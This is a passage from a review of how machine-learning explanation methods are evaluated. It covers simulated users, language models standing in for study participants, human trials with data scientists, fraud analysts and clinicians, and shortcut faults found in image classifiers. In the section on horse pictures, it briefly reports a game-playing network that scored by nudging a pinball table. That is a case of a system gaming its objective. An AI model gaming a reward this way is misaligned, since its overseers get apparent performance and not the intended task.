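The third task uses a data fault from a study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues. In the faulty data, the ages of some people who earn more than $50,000 are missing and have been replaced with the mean age, 38. Each question concerns a different model, trained on a new sample of the census data, and half of the samples contain the fault. One record shows little about a whole dataset, so the agent receives a set of records with the model's predictions and explanations, and has to predict whether the data were faulty. People saw 1,000 explanations at once, as scatter plots of each feature's score against its value. Each condition again had 20 people.

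| Explanation | Agent, 10 records per question | Agent, 1,000 records per question | People, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 84.0% | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| Additive model | 87.7% | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 56.9% | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Predictions only | 57.4% | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

This time LIME did worse than SHAP and the additive model. The paper doesn't explain why, but the definitions of the methods suggest a reason. The fault gives many high earners an age of exactly 38, so the model learns to predict higher incomes at that one age. SHAP and the additive model report how much each age changes the output, so their plots show a spike at 38. LIME fits a simple trend to a neighbourhood of similar cases, which probably smooths out a spike one year wide. The same focus on trends helped LIME with the furniture.

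The results also depend on the strength of the fault. Kaur and colleagues reported changing 10% of the cases, but the team changed 30% because the resulting plots looked more like the published ones. At 10%, the agents' accuracy averaged 82% with SHAP and 75% with the additive model, and it varied greatly between runs. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to a fairly conspicuous fault. For another fault, in which two features carried the same information, the agent reached 99.7% accuracy with SHAP at the highest strength and only 71.9% with the additive model. The team didn't test people on that fault.

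### What an agent's success or failure means

If a well-trained agent can't find the answer, the information is probably missing or hard to extract, and people will probably struggle too. But people may still fail to use information that an agent can find. In the third task, the agent with SHAP made no errors, while people got about a third of the questions wrong. In an extreme case, an explanation could hide the answer in the last decimal place of a score, which an agent could learn to read perfectly but most people would never notice. The team therefore recommends testing only methods that already do well on faithfulness and stability, and giving less weight to an agent's success with complicated explanations.

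A failed test is weak evidence against an explanation method if the agent is badly designed. In the furniture task, an agent that used boosted decision trees instead of a neural network reached only 48% accuracy with LIME after 16 examples, but 99.6% after 64. In the missing-ages task, a network that processed 100 records as one long list reached 57.9% with SHAP, and needed 4.5 times as much data to reach 99.5%. LIME and SHAP were the best methods in these tasks, but a researcher who stopped at the first attempt would have rejected them.

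People may also know things that the agent doesn't. Guo and colleagues point out that even information that reveals little about the answer can help people use their own knowledge. For example, a warning that a model is often wrong might prompt a doctor to rely more on examining the patient. An agent without access to the examination can't benefit from the warning. An agent's failure is therefore stronger evidence when participants could rely only on what is on the screen, as in the furniture task.

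The team also tested whether agents could detect wrong labels in a dog-breed classifier's training data. An agent that received the image and the model's prediction was right more than 95% of the time, while agents that received the image and a heatmap were right 50% to 65% of the time. A researcher with this result would have little reason to run an expensive study of people using those heatmaps.

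### Simulated fraud analysts

These tasks used census records and invented furniture prices. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to the fraud-detection problem that Amarasinghe and colleagues had studied with professional analysts. They tested LIME and two methods for tree models, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter. For each method, they used 1,000 transactions for training and, for evaluation, the 500 that the analysts had reviewed with that method.

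The agent was a random forest. It received the transaction's 112 features, the fraud model's score and an explanation that listed the six most important features, and predicted whether the transaction was fraudulent. The measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

$$\text{regret}=1-\frac{\text{revenue realised}}{\text{revenue possible with perfect decisions}}$$

Lower values are better, and the brackets contain 90% intervals.

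| Information added to the transaction | Fraud model alone | Simulated analyst | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 0.102 | 0.071 (0.054–0.087) | 0.100 (0.081–0.119) |
| Score and LIME | 0.164 | 0.103 (0.061–0.131) | 0.116 (0.087–0.145) |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 0.109 | 0.081 (0.052–0.105) | 0.097 (0.078–0.116) |
| Score only | 0.133 | 0.097 (0.047–0.127) | 0.092 (0.068–0.112) |

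Like the trial with analysts, the simulation found no significant difference between the three methods, or between any of them and the score alone. But the intervals are wide enough to include differences that would matter to a merchant. LIME came last among the three methods for both real and simulated analysts, but this may be due to the transactions it was tested on. The fraud model alone also did worst on those transactions, and its decisions don't depend on the explanations.

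A tie was likely in any case. The three earlier tasks asked about the model, and the explanation gave the agent information about the model that it didn't otherwise have. This task asks about the transaction, and the agent already has the transaction and the score. The argument by Guo and colleagues described earlier implies that an ideal reasoner would learn nothing more from the explanation, which can only make the relevant information easier to find.

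The simulation was of little use for predicting individual decisions. Martin and colleagues measured how well its output separated the transactions that analysts called fraudulent from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.68 and 0.73, about the same as the fraud model's own score.

The methods did differ when the researchers removed the transaction and left only the score and the explanation. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (from 0.071 to 0.072) and rose slightly with TreeSHAP (from 0.081 to 0.097), but with LIME it rose from 0.103 to 0.152. This comparison is fairer than the first because each pair of figures comes from the same transactions. LIME's explanations were also repetitive, using only 31 of the 112 features across all the transactions, compared with 104 for TreeInterpreter.

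Martin and colleagues suggest that analysts might save time by reading a short explanation instead of the full transaction. They interviewed analysts about which features matter but didn't test the idea in a trial. The simulation is a good reason to leave LIME out of such a trial, but it can't show that analysts would do well with the other two methods.

### Language models as simulated users

A SimEval agent learns each task from scratch, so it needs many labelled examples. A language model can instead read the instructions a participant would get. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven language models as participants and reproduced most of its conclusions.

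Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, extended this to 14 models and five studies. They checked whether the models' responses ranked the explanations in the same order as people's responses had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. These figures are less impressive than they look because three of the studies ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three, with no ties, has a 50% chance of a correlation of 0.5 or more. In the study where healthcare workers used explanations to improve a model, two of the three Claude models had a correlation of −0.5.

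A language model may also ignore the explanation and solve the underlying problem itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the outputs were incorrect, so always giving the true class would score 0.5. On several datasets, a language model that received only a task description and the class names scored above 0.7, and explanations changed its predictions little. In one test, a method that described the class "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" got the same average score as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth".

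One version of the procedure in *ConSim* (2025) replaces the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tried this version with an "explanation" that merely named the predicted class. It scored higher than every real method because it revealed which class each label stood for, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation in every test of this kind, so that researchers can tell when a high score comes from leaked answers.

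## Trials with human users

Trials with people can measure whether participants trust a model, whether they understand it, and whether they make correct decisions with its help. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations with people. Explanations usually made participants feel that they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on their trust and on their scores on tests of understanding.

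Researchers often test understanding by asking participants to predict the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at such predictions didn't show whether the explanations helped people with a real task. They also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that explanations can be used to manipulate people into trusting biased models. More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, so a good explanation should lower trust in a faulty model, such as the dog-breed classifier that 200 people rated in the study of planted shortcuts.

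To measure what explanations add, a trial has to compare predictions shown with explanations to predictions shown alone. Lundberg and colleagues had five anaesthesiologists judge the risk of low blood oxygen in recorded operations, with help from a model and SHAP explanations. The doctors judged the risk better with this help than without it, but the trial did not test the model's predictions alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the trial therefore provides no evidence that the explanations themselves were useful.

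Even with the right comparison, higher accuracy may only mean that people follow the model more often. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the model is right in a share $a$ of cases. If a person accepts right advice at a rate $r$ and wrong advice at a rate $w$, the person's accuracy is

$$ar+(1-a)(1-w)$$

With $a=0.8$, $r=0.8$ and $w=0.5$, accuracy is 74%. An explanation that raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points raises accuracy to 80%, although the person has become no better at telling right advice from wrong. Accepting all of the model's advice would also give 80%. People do better than the model alone only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

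### Data scientists

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use the SHAP software package and the additive models in InterpretML. They interviewed six people about common problems, observed 11 using the tools and surveyed 197. According to a summary by Palakh Mignonne Jude, the data scientists tended to over-trust both tools.

The plots of an additive model show exactly what the model computes. The over-trust found with additive models must therefore come from how people read the plots or what they conclude from them, rather than from an unfaithful explanation.

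Observing people using a tool doesn't show how well they would have done without it. The user study run alongside SimEvals made that comparison for one of the faults that Kaur and colleagues used, the missing ages, and found that people did better with SHAP plots than with predictions only. So a tool can help people find a fault and still leave them overconfident.

Experience may change how people use these tools. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists. They found that curiosity motivated the novices, while the experts cared more about efficiency and were more cautious. The study describes these habits, but its sample is too small to estimate how often caution prevents a mistake.

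### Clear models and over-reliance

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 people. The models all made the same predictions but differed in their number of features, and some participants could see how the model worked while others saw a black box. The black-box groups show what people do with the prediction alone.

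Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. Seeing how the model worked made people worse at noticing and correcting a sizeable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Someone who measured only understanding would have preferred the clear model without discovering this problem.

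*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examines whether explanations help a person and a model do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only in tasks where the model alone did better than both the person alone and the two together. In such tasks, people would have done best by always following the model's advice, so anything that made them more likely to follow it would have looked helpful.

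Bansal and colleagues therefore used a model that was about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. People and the model together outperformed either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and it is particularly dangerous when an explanation is meant to be a safety check.

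### Fraud analysts

Professionals may use explanations better than the general public because they know which facts matter and understand the consequences of a mistake. The two trials described earlier each tested this with three fraud analysts. In both, the analysts first saw the transaction alone, then with the model's fraud score, and finally with both the score and an explanation that listed six important features.

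| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per decision | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per decision | 2022: analyst "sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 12% |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 24% |
| With LIME added | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 36% |
| With TreeInterpreter added | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 33% |
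| With SHAP added | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 27% |

The accuracies can't be compared across the two trials because the share of fraudulent transactions differed. Guessing would have scored 50% in the 2021 trial. Approving everything would have scored 85% in the 2022 trial, which is more than the analysts achieved in any condition.

In the 2021 trial, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points higher with an explanation than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this as a significant gain, but *How can I choose an explainer?* reports that none of these differences was statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate when they saw nothing from the model. Seeing the score alone lowered their accuracy almost to the level of guessing, and the explanations seem to have made up only part of that loss. A trial should therefore include people who work without the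 model as well as people who see only its prediction.

In the 2022 trial, the score raised accuracy, mainly because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate purchases. The explanations did not improve accuracy further, but they made the analysts more confident. With LIME, for example, the analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% for the score alone, and they rated the available information more highly. Despite their greater confidence, they referred about as many doubtful cases to a senior colleague as before.

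Practice may account for some of the added confidence, since the analysts saw the explanations after the other conditions. But it can't account for all of it, because confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone when the trial ended with fake explanations. Some of these used randomly chosen features, and others used irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts evidently recognised that the fake explanations were poor, yet they made equally good decisions with them, so their opinion of an explanation was a bad guide to its usefulness.

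### Five trials with clinicians

Several medical trials have compared a model's advice alone with the same kind of advice plus an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first unaided, then with the model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap.

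Two trials concerned melanoma, a skin cancer that can look like a harmless mole. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested 116 clinicians, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 dermatologists. In both trials, the explanations named visual features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of the mole, and marked where the model had found them.

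In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 patients, and measured how far each dose was from the one three specialists had recommended. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work unaided or with one of three kinds of advice from a language model.

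| Task and participants | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation | Significant gain from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | No |
| Skin images, 116 clinicians (2024) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Skin images, 76 dermatologists (2025) | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% | Yes |
| Insulin doses, 8 clinicians | 1.14 units off | 1.01 units off | 0.89 units off | No |
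| Radiology cases, 101 radiologists | Baseline | +5.0 points | +12.2 points | Yes, with step-by-step reasoning |

The neurosurgeons gained 6 percentage points with an explained model, but the column for the prediction alone shows that nearly all of that gain came with the prediction. The remaining 0.8 points correspond to about seven of the 875 readings. Of the decisions that doctors changed because of the heatmap, 31% were changes for the worse.

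### Two melanoma trials with different results

In the 2024 trial, the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%, but their accuracy hardly changed. The clinicians don't seem to have been very selective in this added trust. When the display included the model's certainty, their trust scores averaged 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

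The clinicians' agreement with the model also rose, from 77.1% to 79.5% of cases. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this increase could be due to chance. If the advice was right about 81% of the time, as in the model's own test, acceptance rose by about 2 points for right advice and 5 points for wrong advice. By the formula given earlier, these changes should raise accuracy by about half a point, close to the 0.9 points in the trial.

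The 2025 trial found a gain of 2.8 points. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different result. The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, whereas the earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The model was also more accurate, and it showed only its highest-confidence feature instead of all the features it had detected.

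Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with the prediction alone and then the same images with the explanation added, so some of the gain may have come from practice or a second look. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. The 2024 trial used the same order and found no significant gain, so practice probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. A group that saw the prediction twice, without any explanation, would have shown how much of it came from repetition.

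The dermatologists also remained less accurate than the model, which scored 86.5% on the test set the images came from. In the 753 cases for which the paper compares eye movements, their agreement with the model rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. Some of the gain may therefore have come from following a more accurate model more often. The paper reports no significant difference between the two conditions for cases in which the model was wrong.

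A change in the model's design makes the improvement harder to interpret. In 2024, the model diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two of the characteristic features, so the explanation gave the basis for the diagnosis. The 2025 version has a separate output for the diagnosis, trained partly on images without labelled features, so the diagnosis may no longer be based on the feature shown. That feature may still be a good reason to suspect melanoma, and seeing it can help a dermatologist even if it is a poor account of how the model works.

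### Explanations that doctors approve of

The same issue is more serious in the insulin trial. He et al. found that standard explanations of their model sometimes contradicted medical knowledge, for example by treating a rise in blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin. They added penalties that make the explanation method less likely to produce such statements, and refined the penalties until a panel of doctors was satisfied. The share of explanation items that experts considered fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

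These penalties change the explanation but not the dosing model. If the model sometimes reduces the dose for a bad reason, the improved explanation is less likely to reveal it. Agreement with doctors is therefore a poor test of an explanation that people want to use to find faults.

In the trial, clinicians' average confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 unaided to 7.8 with the recommended dose and 8.5 with the explanation added. Adding the explanation brought doses slightly closer to those of the specialists than the recommended dose alone did, but the difference was not significant. Junior clinicians improved significantly over working unaided, while senior clinicians changed little.

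He and colleagues then used ten cases to test what happens when an explanation is wrong. Without telling the clinicians, they created false explanations by shuffling the features and their contributions. The benefit of the explanations shrank or reversed, especially for the junior clinicians, which shows that the content of the explanations mattered, unlike in the trial with fraud analysts. Because the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from worse doses.

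### Written reasoning from a language model

Of these studies, the trial with radiologists provides the strongest evidence in favor of explanations. Each participant diagnosed 20 published cases, typing in the answer instead of choosing from a list. The advice came from GPT-4, which is an old model as of late 2026. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no justification, another saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

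Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those shown the diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Those shown a list of five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those working unaided.

However, the groups also received advice of different quality. The model was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. This difference of one case in 20 could explain up to about 5 of the 7 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for it in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was correct, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. But when they looked only at cases where the advice was right for all groups or wrong for all groups, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and they found no significant effect. They note that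 this second check leaves out cases in which advice may have made the most difference.

They attribute the benefit to doctors recognising the model's errors better. The figures support this only in comparison with the list of diagnoses. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% of the time with the diagnosis alone, and 63% to 80% of the time when it was the top suggestion in a list of five. The comparison is imprecise because the model made mistakes on different cases in each format, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

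Showing five diagnoses may have produced a poor result because a list can look complete. A doctor who finds the first suggestion unconvincing may choose from the other four instead of thinking of a diagnosis that isn't on it. Doctors commonly use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early, so the format seems to have a different effect when a model supplies the list.

### Counting positive studies

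Ud Din and colleagues searched the medical-imaging literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. The studies involved 861 clinicians in total, but 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer. The review counts how many of the studies with a dedicated measure found a positive effect:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
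|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the 23 positive results for decisions come from studies that compared doctors using an explained model with doctors working unaided, so the count mixes the benefit of the model with the benefit of the explanation. For example, the review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but elsewhere it reports that adding heatmaps to the prediction brought no significant improvement.

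Results are also less favourable in the stronger studies. Only eight of the 51 have a low risk of bias, according to the review. One of these, a trial with 28 clinicians, found that more detailed advice about breast cancer reduced diagnostic accuracy and was harder to understand, but did not change trust. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work with COVID-19 X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. This is weak evidence about the heatmaps in particular, because the doctors seem not to have used the predictions either.

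Self-reports are unreliable measures of understanding as well as of usefulness. In one of the eight studies, 27 eye specialists interpreted six kinds of model output, and many understood less than they thought. This weakens the table's evidence that explanations improve understanding, because much of it comes from asking clinicians how clear they found an explanation.

### Type of explanation, expertise and the chance to check

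Ud Din and colleagues think the type of explanation accounts for much of the variation. They find heatmaps less promising than explanations based on examples or medical concepts, but the direct evidence is limited. The study of examples they rated highest compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heatmap and found the counterfactuals improved understanding, trust and satisfaction. But its 118 participants were not medical experts, so it can't show that doctors would make better diagnoses. For prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heatmap-like explanations poorly, while seven in a separate study responded well to explanations based on concepts. The 2024 melanoma trial also used medical concepts and found no significant gain in accuracy, so the type of explanation can't be the only factor.

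Expertise has no consistent effect either. In the 2024 melanoma trial, clinicians with more experience examining skin images gained slightly more from explanations. The 2025 trial found no such relationship, although it measured experience in years rather than by how often people did this work. In the insulin trial, junior clinicians gained most from good explanations and suffered most from false ones. These results are compatible if novices have more room for improvement but experts are better at judging explanations. Either group could then gain more, depending on the difficulty of the cases and the quality of the explanations.

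A more promising idea is that an explanation helps if it lets the user check the answer. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has black dots at its edge can look for them and reject the advice if they aren't there. A heatmap only marks an area, and Chanda and colleagues warned in 2024 that a doctor who finds a sign of disease there will assume the model relied on it, even if the model was responding to something else.

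Two studies outside the review's main analysis suggest that heatmaps do little to help doctors check a model's advice. In a trial with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. People designed those explanations by hand, so they may differ from what a real explanation method would produce. An eye-tracking study found that physicians did not look at explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

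A good test of this idea would deliberately include wrong advice and change only the explanation. Only six studies in the review explicitly measured protection against wrong advice. In one of them, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the model misclassified them. The two studies with positive results asked doctors to do more than read a justification. One showed ten participants arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other gave 16 participants similar past cases to compare with the new one.

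## Evidence from systems built for use

The strongest evidence for explanation methods comes from faults that nobody planted. In three well-known reports, researchers examined image classifiers with good test scores and concluded that the classifiers relied on irrelevant details. One report studied classifiers trained on a standard benchmark, and the other two studied imitations of published systems for reading chest X-rays. None of the classifiers was in routine use, but they learned their faults from the kind of data that developers work with.

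### Text in the corner of horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network. The other was an older kind of model that summarises patches of an image with statistics called Fisher vectors. Both did well on test images of horses. The researchers explained their outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and gives each pixel $p$ a score $R_p$, so that the scores add up to the output:

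$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's heatmaps mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the picture's source. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing these tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's output for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". Anyone who already suspected the tag could have made the same edits without a heatmap, but nobody had suspected it until the heatmap highlighted it.

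Heatmaps also helped reveal how a network scored in a pinball video game. The heatmaps stopped highlighting the flippers, so the researchers watched the games and found that the network was nudging the table, which rolled the ball back and forth over a switch.

The same team also reported overlooking another shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes of photograph. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. They found this shortcut with SpRAy, which groups heatmaps by similarity, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. SpRAy was much less successful in later tests by Delzer and Bender.

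### Pneumonia and the hospital

The engineer's X-ray classifier closely resembles one that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

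The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the higher figure was misleading, because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, scored 0.861. When tested on each hospital's images separately, the network scored only 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other.

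The heatmaps in this study explain a network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, separate from the pneumonia model. This network was right for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and NIH, and one of the features it used was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. People often cite the study as a case where heatmaps showed a pneumonia model using the token, but the result shows only that such a model could use it. Covering the tokens would have left plenty of other clues, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

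Better evidence that the pneumonia model used the hospital comes from an experiment without any heatmaps. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the rates at the two hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
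| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed at those hospitals and the worse it performed elsewhere. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the gap almost disappeared. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern holds in both directions.

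### COVID-19 detectors

Explanations contributed more to the study of COVID-19 detectors that Oh and Jin used as an example. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated published models that had been trained on badly matched data. The 408 positive images came from scientific articles and websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any difference between these sources was therefore also a difference between positive and negative images.

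The models lost about half their performance at new hospitals in Spain. That drop alone doesn't identify the cause, so the researchers tested other possible causes. Simpler models also performed worse at the new hospitals, and so did the original models when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Saliency maps then suggested which image features might be responsible. Besides the side markers and image edges mentioned earlier, they highlighted written annotations and the shoulders. A second kind of explanation pointed to several of the same features. The researchers trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It altered the lungs, as one would hope, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders.

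To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, also multiplied its odds by about 700. These figures are for individual images, but the controls make it unlikely that editing alone caused the changes.

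DeGrave and colleagues also give a reason for using explanations that the other two studies don't, because some shortcuts work at new hospitals too. Patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently in both the mixed training data and the Spanish data, so a model that used positioning would keep some of its performance in an outside test. They conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results show that a good score on outside data isn't enough, but not how often a saliency map would reveal the remaining problem. The researchers also needed to know how radiologists diagnose COVID-19 to recognise positioning as a shortcut.

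### What case reports leave out

Case reports seldom mention the faults that explanation methods missed, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. A team that sees nothing odd in its heatmaps usually has nothing to publish, whether the model is sound or the heatmaps have failed to reveal its fault. Even the aeroplane padding is on record only because another method found it. Experiments with planted faults do include the misses, and their results are less encouraging.

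Many model faults can also be found without a heatmap. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from X-rays and CT scans. After discarding badly documented papers, they examined 61 in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Forty-seven of the papers tested the model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an outside test, but one of these tests inadvertently used the model's own training images. Some papers used children as the comparison group for adults with COVID-19, so a network could learn to tell children's chests from adults'. Roberts and colleagues found these faults by reading the methods and tracing where the images came from.

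### Covering the lungs and comparing subgroups

If a network diagnoses lung disease properly, it should fail when the lungs are hidden. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection. They blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs in every image and trained networks on what was left. The networks still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray. A radiology resident who examined a sample of images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

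This shows that the rest of the image contains information about the diagnosis but, as with remove-and-retrain, not that a network trained on full images would use it. The team therefore also used masked images to test networks trained on full ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. Part of this may be missingness bias, because an isolated pair of lungs on a black background looks very unlike the training images. A mask that follows the exact shape of the lungs also leaves their outline and the heart visible. The result is a strong warning that the networks may rely on information outside the lungs, but further tests would have to establish what they used.

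On some X-rays, SHAP maps showed that pacemakers contributed to a diagnosis of an enlarged heart, an understandable shortcut because the two often occur together. On others, the maps highlighted areas near the edge of the image for no apparent reason.

The same study shows how masking can miss a shortcut. In photographs of the back of the eye, doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc. Networks did little better than chance when the disc was masked, so they seemed to use the right part of the image. But the results changed sharply when Sourget and colleagues varied the size of the area they masked or left visible around the disc, which suggests that the networks relied on the disc's size, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. A SHAP map highlighted the disc, as it would have for a network that examined the disc correctly, so it couldn't show whether the networks used this shortcut.

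Subgroup tests compare a model's performance on images with and without a suspected shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray usually means someone has already made the diagnosis. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) asked two data science students to label the drains in a public collection. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.85 when the positive images contained drains and 0.77 when they didn't. On images from another hospital, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. An earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a larger gap, 0.94 against 0.77.

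The lower figures matter most in practice, because the patients who need a diagnosis are those without a drain. The model does worse on these patients, whatever the cause. The comparison can't prove that the drain itself caused the gap, since the lungs of treated and untreated patients may also look different.

A subgroup test requires someone to suspect the drain and label it, whereas masking only requires knowing where the disease should be visible. The engineer could therefore use masking without knowing about the hospital tag. If she covered the lungs and the classifier's predictions stayed the same, she would know that they depended on something else. A heatmap might then help her find it.

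### Who uses explanations

Engineers are also the main users of explanation methods in organisations, according to *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* by Bhatt and colleagues (2020). In its interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations, most explanations served engineers who were debugging their own models, and fewer were for the people affected by a model's decisions. The more recent interviews by Naqvi and colleagues can't show whether this has changed, because they included only data scientists.

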